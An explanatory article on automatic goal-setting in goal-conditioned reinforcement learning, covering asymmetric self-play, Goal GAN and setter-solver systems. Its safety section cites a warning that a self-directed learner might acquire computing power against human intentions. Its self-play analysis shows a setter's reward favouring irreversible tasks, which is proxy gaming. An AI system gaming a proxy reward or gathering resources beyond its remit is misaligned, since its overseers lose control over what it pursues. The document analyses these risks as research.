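# Goal-proposing teachers and asymmetric self-play in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

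## Goals, policies and why one component sets goals for another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to earn higher scores later. People usually decide what earns a score, but in some systems a second component makes part of that decision by proposing goals for the program to practise on. The component that proposes goals is the setter (called Alice, the teacher, the generator or the proposer in particular systems), and the component that trains on them is the solver (Bob, or the student). In many of these systems the setter also learns, and its reward depends on the solver's performance.

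For a robot in a maze, the state is the square it stands on, and the actions are moves north, south, east or west. The reward is a number the training program gives after each move, such as 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. The policy is the rule that picks a move for each square, at first more or less at random. An episode is one attempt, from the start until the robot succeeds or reaches a time limit. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward in an episode.

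### The goal as an input

A policy of this kind works for only one exit. If someone moves the exit, the robot has to start learning again. A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), takes the goal g as an input alongside the current state s and gives the probability of choosing each action a. One neural network can then learn to reach any square in the maze. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work by Schmidhuber and Huber in 1990 and 1991, where extra input patterns encoded the task to carry out next. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) lists navigation by coordinates, vision-guided robot manipulation and the automation of software interfaces among the problems the formalism now covers.

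The usual reward is 1 if the state satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) defines a state s as satisfying goal g when d(f(s), g) ≤ ε, where f keeps only the part of the state that the goal is about, d measures distance, and ε is the tolerance. In one of the paper's test cases, a simulated four-legged "ant" has a 41-dimensional state, but a goal is only two numbers, the target position of the ant's centre of mass. The ant succeeds when its centre of mass comes within 0.5 of that point. Since the episode ends on success, the total reward is either 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of reaching the goal in the time allowed. Training aims to make that probability high on average over all the goals.

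The check d(f(s), g) ≤ ε is an example of a success test, and a reward that arrives only when the test passes is a sparse reward. Designers could instead reward the robot for getting closer to the goal, but closeness is hard to define. In a maze, a square on the far side of a wall may be one step away in a straight line but take forty moves to reach. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) mentions earlier work that needed a cost function with five carefully weighted terms to train a policy to stack one brick on another. The paper's own method did better with sparse rewards than with hand-shaped ones.

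### Why random goals stall learning

An untrained policy almost never earns a sparse reward. Suppose the exit is ten moves away and only one of the four possible moves is right at each step. Ten random moves then reach the exit about once in a million tries. If the exit is twenty moves away, the chance is about one in a trillion. Every failed episode returns 0, so an algorithm that favours actions that led to more reward has no basis for preferring the actions in one failed episode over those in another.

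Andrychowicz and colleagues built a toy problem to show the effect. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a target string chosen at random for each episode. The reward is −1 at each step until the state matches the target. A standard deep reinforcement learning method solved the problem only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible strings. They argue that a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states would not have helped, because the space of strings is too big to search.

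Real tasks can be at least as bad. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, ran a random policy on simulated robot-arm tasks such as putting a lid on a box. The policy did not succeed once in 600,000 episodes (75 million steps) of each task.

Drawing goals uniformly from everything expressible adds a second kind of waste, because many of those goals may be impossible. Florensa and colleagues illustrate this with a point that can move only inside a narrow strip of a larger space. In two dimensions the strip fills 20% of the space, and each added dimension reduces that share to 6% of its previous value. A setter that ignores this will train the solver almost entirely on goals that no policy could reach.

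### Curricula, by hand and automatic

The remedy is to start with easy goals. In the maze above, the policy reaches a goal two moves away by luck one time in sixteen. Once it reaches that square reliably, a goal two moves further on needs only two more lucky moves. Five such stages cover the ten moves at odds of one in sixteen each, compared with one in a million for all ten at once. This calculation relies on an assumption stated explicitly by Florensa and colleagues, that a policy that has learned some goals will at least occasionally reach others close by. If it doesn't, learning easy goals won't help it learn hard ones.

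The order and difficulty of the goals form a curriculum. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL*, Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2020) trace the idea in machine learning to 1985, when Selfridge and co-workers trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart, starting with long, light poles and gradually moving to shorter, heavier ones.

A person who writes a curriculum by hand has to know which goals are feasible, which are stepping stones to others, and how good the solver currently is, which changes throughout training. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chemist who wants to synthesise a particular molecule and would first have to list several easier molecules for the program to make. This difficulty has led to interest in automating the curriculum. Portelas and colleagues define an automatic curriculum as a mechanism that learns to match training situations to the learner's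 current abilities. Many such mechanisms look for goals of intermediate difficulty, at which the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

The simplest automatic method needs no setter. Hindsight relabelling treats a state that the solver reached by accident as if it had been the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues, who introduced it, give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the learner can treat it as a success for that other goal. The program stores each episode, replaces the original goal with one that the episode achieved, recomputes the rewards and trains on both versions. This works only with learning algorithms that can use data gathered under a different goal, and it requires a way to find, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. With relabelling, the method that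 had solved the problem only up to 13 bits solved it up to 50.

Relabelling does not decide which goals the solver should attempt, and that choice can affect whether training succeeds. On a task where a robot arm had to lift a box to a point in the air, Andrychowicz and colleagues at first could not train any policy unless half the episodes began with the box already in the gripper. They later found that they could drop this help if they included some easier goals, with the target on the table.

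### Two forerunners of the setter

Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, separated choosing goals from reaching them. In their architecture, SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity), an upper level picks a point in a space of possible outcomes, such as positions of a robot's hand, and a lower level tries to reach it. Because the robot chooses among outcomes instead of movements, it learns to push a ball in ten directions before it learns ten ways to push the ball forward, as they intended.

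The upper level divides the space into regions and tracks the robot's competence in each. In the simplest version, competence is minus the squared distance between the goal and the point where the attempt ended, or zero, the best score, if the miss is within the tolerance. The program measures how interesting a region is by the absolute change in competence between the older and newer halves of the most recent attempts there. Regions the robot has mastered score near zero, as do regions beyond its reach, where it keeps missing by the same margin. Regions score high when competence is rising or falling. Including falling competence is deliberate, because a robot with a damaged limb should practise again what it used to be able to do.

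Typically 70% of goals come from regions picked in proportion to this interest, 20% come from anywhere in the space, and 10% lie close to the worst earlier attempt in an interesting region. Baranes and Oudeyer tested the scheme on a jointed arm, a walking four-legged robot and an arm with a fishing rod, and found that learning was significantly more efficient than with randomly chosen goals. Florensa and colleagues reported a weakness when they adapted the scheme to their ant: regions that were already finely divided received more and more of the goals, which slowed the spread into new territory. However, they were comparing their own adaptation of the scheme with their own competing method.

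The other forerunner, *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011), is more abstract and much more ambitious. It proposes a program that searches for a new task together with a change to its own problem-solving code. The program accepts a pair only after showing that the old solver cannot do the task, that the changed solver can, and that the changed solver can still do everything learned before. Because the search takes the first pair that passes, it tends to find tasks that need the least computation to invent, solve and verify. Much of the computation goes into the last check, since the list of old skills keeps growing. Schmidhuber also admits that the search is greedy, so a long run of easy discoveries can delay a hard and valuable one.

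### Is a setter necessary?

The single-goal experiment by Liu and colleagues raises doubts about whether a solver needs another component to set its goals. They gave the solver one hard goal throughout training, with no easier goals and no reward. On four tasks, it beat the same algorithm trained on human-designed goals ranging from easy to hard. The first success came after an average of 3,197 attempts for the lid and the box, and 15,895 for pushing a peg into a hole. The solver learned to move its hand, then to push objects, then to pick them up, though nobody had set these skills as goals.

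Part of the explanation is that, although only one goal directs the robot's behaviour, the policy also trains on many other states from its own past episodes as if they were goals. It did worse when Liu and colleagues removed this training. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another mechanism, which creates a curriculum of sorts inside the solver. The solver is in effect drawn to states that resemble the goal in its learned internal representation. Each failed episode makes the states along the way resemble the goal less, which pushes the search elsewhere, and success has the opposite effect.

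So a separate setter is one of several sources of a curriculum. Network depth can also improve performance. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) reports gains of 2 to 50 times from much deeper networks. The case for a setter seems strongest where nobody can name the one hard goal in advance, or where the designers want a broad set of skills. Liu and colleagues compared their method with only one system that proposes its own subgoals, so their result does not establish how the setters built since 2017 would have performed.

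### The four parts that designers fix

People decide four things before a setter starts, however freely it then seems to choose goals. The goal space is the set of all goals the setter can express. The success test determines whether the solver has reached a goal. The setter's reward, or the criterion used in its place, determines which goals it comes to favour. The validity rule, which some systems omit, rejects or penalises certain proposals. The maze column below shows one possible design.

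| Part | Maze robot | SAGG-RIAC | PowerPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal space | Squares of the maze | A space of outcomes, such as hand positions | A user-defined set of task descriptions |
| Success test | The robot stands on the square | The attempt ends within a set tolerance of the goal | A checking procedure that comes with each task |
| Setter's reward | 1 if the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others | Recent change in competence | None; the first pair to pass wins |
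| Validity rule | Reject squares inside walls | None in advance; a time-out ends hopeless attempts | The old solver must fail; the new one must pass this task and all earlier ones |

The setter can choose goals only within these limits. If the goal space consists of squares, no amount of training will lead the setter to propose opening a door. *A tale of two goals* (2025) notes that goals generally cover only part of the state, such as the position of a robot's centre of mass but not the arrangement of its limbs. The success test ignores whatever the goal leaves out, so an ant that reached its target point upside down would pass.

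The limits can also be very wide. PowerPlay's user may allow every task that a computer can describe, and Schmidhuber observes that there are then few limits to what the system may do.

The setter's reward is nearly always a proxy for what the designers want, which is good performance on some external task. Portelas and colleagues express the ideal objective as performance on the target tasks after a given amount of training, and explain that designers use substitutes such as learning progress or diversity because this objective is hard to optimise directly. A setter can do well on the substitute without improving performance on the external task. Schmidhuber concedes that PowerPlay's self-made tasks may even slow down the learning of tasks that people add from outside.

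### The safety question

The safety of a self-generated objective, meaning a goal the system selects for itself, depends on both the goal it is pursuing now and the criterion by which it chooses goals, which determines what it will pursue later, when the solver can do more. People ask about both because they disagree on whether such systems should exist. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) reports the view that only agents that generate and select their own problems will acquire open-ended skills, while others hold that self-directed systems are dangerous. Schmidhuber, who designed one such system, PowerPlay, advised against letting a general version of it loose on a computer network where it might control physical devices or acquire more computing power, since its curiosity "may conflict with human intentions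 on occasion".

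## Asymmetric self-play: Alice sets a task and Bob undoes or repeats it (2017)

SAGG-RIAC and PowerPlay both require designers to describe the possible goals in advance. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) replaced this description with a demonstration. Alice, the setter, proposes a task by controlling the robot or game character for a while and then stopping. Bob, the solver, then takes over and must undo or repeat what Alice did. In ordinary self-play, such as a backgammon program training against itself, both sides compete for the game's own reward. Alice and Bob have different jobs, and their rewards depend only on how long each of them takes.

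### One episode in each version

In the reverse version, Alice acts first, and Bob must then return the environment to its starting state, s₀. Alice's policy takes the current state and s₀ as inputs, while Bob's takes the current state and a target state s\*, which in this version is s₀. For example, in a small maze with a door that opens and closes with a key switch, Alice might walk to the switch, open the door and choose a special action called STOP, which passes control to Bob. Bob then has to close the door and walk back to where Alice began. The episode ends when the state matches the target or when Alice and Bob have together used up the time limit, t_Max.

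In the repeat version, STOP also resets the maze. Bob starts at s₀ with the door closed and must reach the state in which Alice stopped, so Bob has to open the door and end up standing by the key switch. Bob can take a different route from Alice's because success depends only on the final state.

Requiring Bob to match the target state exactly is too strict in some environments. When states are continuous, he only has to come within a set margin of the target. When the agent sees only part of its surroundings, he only has to reach a state that looks the same. In the maze, for example, an agent in the dark can see only the light switch, so if Alice started with the light off, Bob can leave the door open and still succeed.

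Because Alice sets each task by doing it, nobody has to write down a goal space, invent a way to communicate the goal to Bob, or filter out impossible goals. In the repeat version, Alice has just shown that the target is reachable from s₀. In the reverse version, Bob may not be able to return to s₀ from where Alice stopped, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues restrict this version to environments that are reversible or nearly so. They restrict the repeat version to environments that the program can reset. In slides for a talk of the same title, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus give a stricter condition for the reverse version, requiring that actions can be reversed in the same amount of time.

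Self-play is meant to prepare Bob for an external task, such as reaching a flag on the far side of the door. Training mixes self-play episodes with episodes of this task, in which Bob acts alone, with the target input set to zero, and earns the external reward. The aim is for Bob to need fewer of these episodes after learning from Alice how the environment works. *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Sukhbaatar, Denton and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, adds a higher-level policy that directs the one trained in self-play by giving it a series of sub-goals.

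### What Alice and Bob earn

Each side receives its reward at the end of the self-play episode:

R_B = −γ·t_B

R_A = γ·max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A is the number of steps Alice takes, including STOP, and t_B is the number Bob takes. The constant γ puts these rewards on the same scale as the external reward. (Many papers instead use γ for the discount on future rewards.) If Bob fails, t_B equals the time Alice left over, t_Max − t_A.

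In the maze experiments, Sukhbaatar and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and t_Max to 80. The figures below are calculated from the formulas with those settings.

| Alice's steps (t_A) | Bob's attempt | Bob's steps (t_B) | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Succeeds quickly | 4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 5 | Succeeds slowly | 12 | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| 5 | Fails | 75 | 7.0 | −7.5 |
| 30 | Fails | 50 | 2.0 | −5.0 |
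| 40 | Fails | 40 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 2, one of them irreversible (reverse version) | Fails | 78 | 7.6 | −7.8 |

When t_A is 5, Alice's reward for a task that Bob cannot do is ten times the reward for a task that Bob does in 12 steps. On tasks that Bob fails, each extra step Alice takes lowers Alice's reward by 0.2, because it raises t_A by one and takes one step from Bob's remaining time. Alice therefore does best by finding the quickest task that Bob cannot yet do. Sukhbaatar and colleagues expect such a task to be only slightly too hard for Bob, so that Bob soon learns it, Alice's reward falls and Alice has to find something slightly harder. The reward has no term for novelty, so Alice can keep earning it by choosing a state that Bob has visited many times but still has trouble reaching.

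The curriculum depends on Bob learning the tasks that give Alice high rewards, but the reward formulas do not ensure that he will. If Bob always fails a five-step task, he receives −7.5 every time, so he still depends on an occasional lucky success, as with any sparse reward. The later robot-arm system in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021) reduces this dependence by also training Bob on Alice's trajectories.

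The last row of the table is worrying. Suppose the maze had a door that locked permanently behind the agent. In the reverse version, Alice could step through it and stop, for t_A = 2 and a reward of 7.6. No other task could give her a higher reward, since a single action followed by STOP is the shortest way to change anything. Bob could not learn to reduce her reward, because he would have no way back. In the repeat version, the same step would soon give her no reward, because Bob would start on the near side of the door and could learn to walk through it in one step.

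No experiment in the paper tests this calculation. The switches in the maze can be flipped back, and the restriction to nearly reversible environments is meant to exclude irreversible tasks. Sukhbaatar and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which a way back exists but is much longer than the way out. Alice's best policy may then be to propose that one challenge all the time, leaving Bob with no reason to learn the fastest routes elsewhere. The protection against irreversible tasks therefore comes from the designers' choice of environment, since the reward alone would especially encourage Alice to set them.

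### Why Bob should learn the fastest routes

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that if Alice and Bob reach an equilibrium, meaning that neither can earn more unless the other changes, then Bob has learned the fastest route from any state to any other.

The first step is to show that Alice earns nothing at equilibrium. If Alice earned a positive reward on some challenge, Bob would be taking longer than Alice on it. Bob could then earn more by switching to the fastest route, which is at most as long as Alice's. This contradicts the assumption that Bob cannot improve.

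Now suppose Bob is slower than necessary on some challenge. If Alice ever proposes it, Bob could earn more by speeding up, which again contradicts the equilibrium. If Alice never proposes it, she could earn a positive reward by proposing it and taking the fastest route, because Bob is slower. This also contradicts the equilibrium, where Alice earns nothing. Bob must therefore complete every challenge as fast as possible.

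The argument assumes a finite set of states in which the current state alone determines the result of each move. Each policy must be a table with a separate entry for every pair of current and target states, so that improving one entry leaves the others unchanged. The game must be the repeat version, or the reverse version in a perfectly reversible environment. The starting states must also be random and cover the whole environment, or Alice could not propose every challenge.

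Even then, the time limit leaves a gap in the argument. With a limit of 80 steps, a challenge that takes Alice 40 steps or more earns her no reward even if Bob fails completely, so she has no incentive to expose his weakness on long routes. Counting STOP as one of Alice's steps leaves a smaller gap, because Bob can be one step slower than the fastest route without Alice earning a reward. The claim is safest for routes well under half the limit.

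The claim also applies only at equilibrium, which training may never reach. Practical algorithms make small changes to a policy instead of jumping to the best response. Sukhbaatar and colleagues explain that Alice might then never find the tasks that Bob does badly, so at most one can guarantee that Bob is fast on the tasks she does propose. They say that no guarantee remains once neural networks replace the tables. Evidence for the method in realistic settings must therefore come from experiments.

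### Five experiments

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the method in five environments, running each condition ten times from different random starting points. They trained with policy gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. Their main measure was how many episodes of the external task Bob needed. They did not count self-play episodes because these use no external reward. That makes sense if reward is hard to obtain and interaction with the environment is easy, which the slides list as an assumption, but the results are less informative about how much total experience Bob needed.

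The simplest environment was a hallway of 25 positions. Bob's external task was to move from one random position to another within 30 steps and stop there. This task is almost identical to the reverse game, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues do not present the experiment as unsupervised learning, but it shows what a trained Alice contributes. They compared self-play with policy gradient alone, with an Alice that moved at random until time ran out, and with a bonus for visiting less familiar positions. Policy gradient alone learned slowly because it had few early successes. The random Alice helped Bob at first but later held him back, because he never practised long trips. The trained Alice set harder tasks as Bob improved, and self-play eventually matched the exploration bonus, whose size the researchers had tuned for the task.

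The second environment was the maze with the light and the door, built in MazeBase, a framework for small grid games. In the external task, the agent begins in the dark with the door closed and has to turn on the light, open the door with the key switch, go through it and reach a flag, in that order. Self-play had no such objective. Bob learned the task quickly when self-play used the repeat version and half of its episodes began with the light off. Training on the external task alone took much longer. Replacing Alice with a random policy again worked less well.

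In one training run in the maze, Alice at first touched no objects before stopping. Later, Alice used one object, and then two and three in the same episode, taking longer each time before handing over to Bob. The random Alice never used more than one. The trained Alice's progression is the curriculum that the rewards should produce, although it comes from a single run.

#### When practice does not match the task

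The benefit in the maze depended on how often the light was off when a self-play episode began. In the external task it is always off, so Bob needs to learn to turn it on. In the reverse version, he learns this if the light usually starts on, because Alice learns to turn it off and Bob learns to turn it back on. If it usually starts off, Bob learns not to turn it on. The repeat version works better when the light usually starts off, because Bob needs to begin in the dark often enough to practise dealing with it.

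When Sukhbaatar and colleagues started the light off in only 30% of self-play episodes, the reverse version worked well and the repeat version did poorly. They then varied that share from 10% to 90%. Each version gave a significant speed-up when self-play resembled the external task, and the speed-up shrank when self-play encouraged the wrong habit. The results may understate the harm, because they scored an unsuccessful run as a speed-up of one, which means no difference from training without self-play.

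The formulas for Alice's and Bob's rewards were the same throughout this test. Alice's reward is based on the difference between two times and does not depend on the flag, so it cannot favour tasks that prepare Bob to reach the flag. Whether the resulting practice helps depends on how the designers set up the environment.

#### Continuous control and StarCraft

In Mountain Car, a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley must build momentum by going back and forth, and it earns a reward only when it escapes. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version of self-play here, because returning to the bottom is far easier than climbing out, so undoing Alice's climb would teach Bob little. Bob had to match Alice's final position and speed to within a combined distance of 0.2. Policy gradient alone never solved the task. When self-play made up 1% of training, policy gradient did about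 as well as two leading exploration methods, VIME, which adds a reward for surprise, and SimHash, which adds one for reaching rarely visited states.

In SwimmerGather, the agent controls a worm with two joints in a simulated fluid. The external task is to eat green apples, worth +1 each, and avoid red bombs, worth −1. Self-play had no apples or bombs, and Bob only had to return to within 0.3 of Alice's starting position. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried self-play with two policy gradient algorithms, Reinforce and TRPO (trust region policy optimization). Reinforce failed completely without self-play. With it, both algorithms began earning reward significantly earlier than VIME or SimHash and ended at about the same level as SimHash.

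This comparison is weaker than it looks. Sukhbaatar and colleagues took the curves for VIME and SimHash from an earlier paper with a different setup. In their own runs, each action lasted 150 simulation frames instead of 50, so the worm made about a third as many decisions per episode, which may have made exploration easier. They also didn't count self-play steps, which made up 75% of the training steps in the TRPO runs, so Bob's total experience was four times what they counted.

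The last test used the opening of a game of StarCraft, without enemies. The agent starts with four workers and earns +1 for each Marine (a type of soldier) it has built after 200 steps, or a little over three minutes. It has to mine minerals, save enough to build a barracks, and then train Marines there. Reproducing an exact game state is almost impossible, so Bob passed if he had at least as many minerals, buildings and units of each type as Alice had. Self-play greatly sped up learning, and the agent ended with more Marines than it did with an exploration bonus based on the same counts. Self-play also beat the bonus in longer episodes of 300 steps, where making more than six Marines also requires a supply depot.

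This is probably the most impressive of the five results, because many steps have to go right in sequence before the first reward arrives. But the success test helped. One of the counts Bob had to match was the number of Marines, so self-play could involve practising the external task itself.

### Why Alice can get stuck

Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge that maximising average reward pushes Alice towards the single hardest task for Bob, when Bob would benefit more from a wide range of hard tasks. In the swimmer experiment, they plotted where Alice stopped and found that Alice had a preferred direction, and mostly taught Bob to swim that way instead of between any two points. The researchers suggest training several Alices with a penalty for behaving alike, or changing Alice's objective to reward more varied behaviour.

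In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) reported a more serious problem with asymmetric self-play, which they adapted for comparison with their own method of teaching a policy to reach one fixed goal from many starting positions. Alice began at the goal, moved away and stopped, and Bob had to get back. In a maze with a simulated point as the agent, Bob at first learned faster than with starting positions chosen uniformly at random, but progress then stalled with at least 40% of the starting positions still unlearned.

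Florensa and colleagues attribute this partly to how they represented Alice's policy. In a continuous action space, a policy is commonly represented as a bell curve centred on one preferred action, and such a policy tends to settle on one direction. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had divided continuous actions into a few separate options, which lets a policy keep trying several directions. Florensa and colleagues accept that this reduces the problem, but point out that the original experiments still showed some narrowing.

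Their other explanation concerns Alice's reward. If Bob improves faster than Alice, he may learn to return from every place she currently reaches in less time than she took to get there. Alice then earns zero for all of them. Small changes to her policy also earn zero, so she has the same sparse-reward problem that she was supposed to solve for Bob.

To illustrate this, Florensa and colleagues built an artificial Bob that could return to the goal from anywhere within a certain radius, in a time proportional to the distance, but from nowhere outside that radius. After ten rounds of training, Alice had settled on one small patch just outside the circle, although every other point at that distance would have earned the same reward. The researchers then enlarged the circle to imitate a jump in Bob's skill. Alice stayed in the same patch, even though it was now inside the circle and earned no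 reward. They considered making Alice's actions more random or resetting its policy, but expected neither to be enough in a realistic task, where Alice would have to learn behaviour as complex as Bob's to find anything Bob could not do.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues answer a similar criticism in a footnote. An early version of Florensa and colleagues' 2018 paper on automatic goal generation had suggested that asymmetric self-play was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues reply that this analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's policy relative to Alice's, which they consider unlikely in practice.

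This is a fair objection to the demonstration with the artificial Bob, where the experimenters made the jump themselves. It does not explain the maze result, where Bob was learning normally and Alice still stalled. But that result comes from a competing team's adaptation of the method, which used a type of policy that the original experiments had avoided. Florensa and colleagues also note in the 2018 paper that asymmetric self-play was not specifically designed for the problem they applied it to. It therefore remains uncertain how often Bob overtakes Alice under the original design. The drift towards a single direction is better established, since both teams observed it in their own experiments.

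## Goal GAN and setter-solver: generating goals of intermediate difficulty

Alice's reward encouraged her to set Bob impossible tasks. In Goal GAN (Florensa et al., 2018), the setter learns to propose goals of intermediate difficulty, which excludes goals that are impossible or that the solver has mastered. The setter outputs a goal's coordinates directly instead of acting the goal out as Alice did.

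### How the generator learns

The setter is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Goodfellow and co-workers introduced in 2014. A GAN learns to produce new examples that resemble a given collection, such as photographs of faces. It consists of two neural networks: a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which gives each image a score. Training adjusts the discriminator to score real photographs higher and generated images lower, and adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. If both networks keep improving, the generated images become hard to tell from the photographs.

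In Goal GAN, goals take the place of images, and the collection to imitate consists of goals at the right difficulty for the solver. That collection changes as the solver learns, so the program repeats four steps in every round:

1. The generator produces new goals, which make up two thirds of the round's goals. The other third comes from a replay list of earlier goals.
2. The solver practises on all of them.
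3. The program labels each goal according to how often the solver reached it.
4. The labels train the discriminator and the generator, which then supplies new goals for the next round.

The replay list is meant to stop the solver from forgetting what it has learned. To avoid near-copies, the program adds a goal only if it is farther than the success tolerance from every goal already on the list. The program also adds random noise to the generator's output, which places some goals a little beyond the familiar ones.

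A goal receives the label y_g = 1 if it belongs to the set of goals of intermediate difficulty in round i:

GOID_i = {g : R_min ≤ R^g(π_i) ≤ R_max}

Here π_i is the solver's policy in that round, and R^g(π_i) is its probability of reaching goal g within the time limit. Florensa and colleagues set R_min to 0.1 and R_max to 0.9. Goals with probabilities outside this range receive y_g = 0. The table applies the rule to three invented results for the ant in a maze.

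| Goal | Result | Success rate | Label y_g | Score the discriminator should give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One metre from the start | 4 successes in 4 attempts | 1.00 | 0 | −1 |
| Just past the first corner | 1 success in 4 attempts | 0.25 | 1 | +1 |
| Inside a wall | 0 successes in 4 attempts | 0.00 | 0 | −1 |

In the experiments, most goals got at most four attempts. For these goals, any R_min between 0 and 0.25 gives the same labels, as does any R_max between 0.75 and 1. Such a goal qualifies if the solver has both succeeded and failed at least once, so a goal with a single attempt can never qualify.

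Labels based on so few attempts are noisy. A goal that the solver reaches only 5% of the time still has a 19% chance of at least one success in four attempts. To test whether better labels would help, Florensa and colleagues gave each goal three fresh attempts with the updated policy, and the ant learned only slightly faster. Choosing goals by learning progress, as SAGG-RIAC does, gave very similar results, though it needed more attempts.

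The two networks then minimise these losses:

Discriminator: E_g[y_g(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y_g)(D(g) + 1)²] + E_z[(D(G(z)) + 1)²]

Generator: E_z[D(G(z))²]

D(g) is the discriminator's score for goal g, and G(z) is the goal that the generator makes from random numbers z. E_g is an average over the goals from the round just finished, and E_z an average over newly generated ones. The discriminator's first term pushes the scores of suitable goals towards 1. The second pushes the scores of goals that were too easy or too hard towards −1, and the third does the same for newly generated goals. The generator's loss pushes the scores of its goals towards 0, the discriminator's best compromise between 1 and −1 where suitable and generated goals are equally common.

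Florensa and colleagues added the second term, which the ordinary least-squares GAN lacks, so that the discriminator could also learn from negative examples. In the ant maze, about 20% of the goals in each round, or roughly 60 out of 300, were at the right difficulty. An ordinary GAN would learn only from those 60. With the extra term, a failed goal inside a wall lowers the discriminator's score for that spot, and the generator learns to avoid it.

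An untrained policy would fail at almost every random goal, leaving the generator with no suitable examples to learn from. Goal GAN therefore begins by running the untrained policy, recording where it goes, and training the generator to propose those places as goals. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the need for careful initialisation and the instability of GAN training as weaknesses of Goal GAN.

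### Results with the ant and the moving point

Florensa and colleagues first trained the four-legged ant to reach any point in a 10-by-10-metre square. In a second version, they put it in a U-shaped maze that occupied the central 6 by 6 metres, so at least 64% of the square was out of reach. The ant had 500 time steps to reach each goal.

Averaged over ten runs, Goal GAN learned faster than all the alternatives in both settings. Uniform sampling did very badly because most of its goals were impossible or far too hard. Giving the ant a reward of minus its distance to the goal at every step didn't fix this, and the ant learned to stay still. SAGG-RIAC and asymmetric self-play did better than uniform sampling but not as well as Goal GAN. Florensa and colleagues point out that the plots make asymmetric self-play look more efficient than it is because they leave out Alice's practice episodes.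 Alice needs as many episodes as Bob, so counting hers would at least halve the method's efficiency.

In the open square, the generated goals formed a ring that grew outwards from the starting point. In the maze, they shifted to new stretches of the corridor as the ant improved.

Two variants help explain Goal GAN's advantage. The first variant trained the GAN on every goal from the previous round, ignoring the labels. Its goals spread outwards because of the added noise, but at a pace unrelated to the ant's progress, and the ant learned more slowly. The second drew random reachable goals, tested each one and kept only those of intermediate difficulty. This takes orders of magnitude more attempts, so it serves as an upper bound on what the generator could achieve. Goal GAN came quite close to this bound.

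The next test used a simulated point in a maze with several branching paths, where goals of the right difficulty can lie in separate places at once. The generator kept proposing goals in all of these places. Coverage, the average success rate over all reachable goals, rose from 0.014 in round 1 to 0.53 in round 10, 0.78 in round 30 and 0.98 in round 100.

The last test was the point confined to a narrow strip of a larger space, described earlier. Florensa and colleagues report that 0.023% of the six-dimensional space is reachable, but the strip's stated measurements imply about 0.0003%. Uniform sampling got much worse as the number of dimensions grew, while Goal GAN declined far less. A reward for getting closer to the goal worked perfectly because the best route is a straight line. Goal GAN had to find the strip without that reward, which is good evidence that the generator can find a tiny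 reachable region. However, the untrained point is already inside the region, and the generator starts from the places it visits.

### Setter-solver: separating the impossible from the too hard

Early in training, a point inside a wall and a point at the far end of the maze both have a success rate of 0. Goal GAN gives them the same label, although the second will become a useful goal later. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) distinguish these cases in *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*. They call a goal valid if some policy could reach it, and define its feasibility as the probability that the current solver will. The far end of the maze is valid throughout training, but its feasibility starts near zero.

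The setter-solver system has three networks. The solver is an ordinary goal-conditioned policy with a sparse reward. The judge learns from the solver's results to predict the feasibility of any goal. The setter takes random numbers z and a requested feasibility f, and outputs a goal S(z, f). During training, f varies uniformly between 0 and 1, so the solver practises on easy, medium and hard goals. The judge can learn from a single attempt per goal, whereas Goal GAN needs several attempts to estimate a success rate.

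The setter minimises the sum of three losses:

Validity: E[−log p(S⁻¹(g + ξ, f))], averaged over goals g that the solver has achieved

Feasibility: E[(J(S(z, f)) − log(f / (1 − f)))²]

Coverage: E[log p(S(z, f))]

The validity loss discourages impossible goals. S⁻¹ is the inverse of the setter, which maps a goal back to the random numbers that would have produced it, and ξ is a little added noise. Lowering this loss makes the setter more likely to propose goals the solver has reached, including those it reached without aiming for them. This applies the idea behind hindsight relabelling to the setter.

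The feasibility loss keeps goals close to the requested difficulty. J is the judge's predicted chance of success expressed as log-odds, so 50% is 0 and 25% is about −1.1. The loss is the squared difference between J and the log-odds of the requested chance. If the requested chance is 25% and the judge predicts 50% for the setter's goal, the loss is 1.1², or about 1.2. The coverage loss encourages variety by penalising a setter that concentrates on a few goals.

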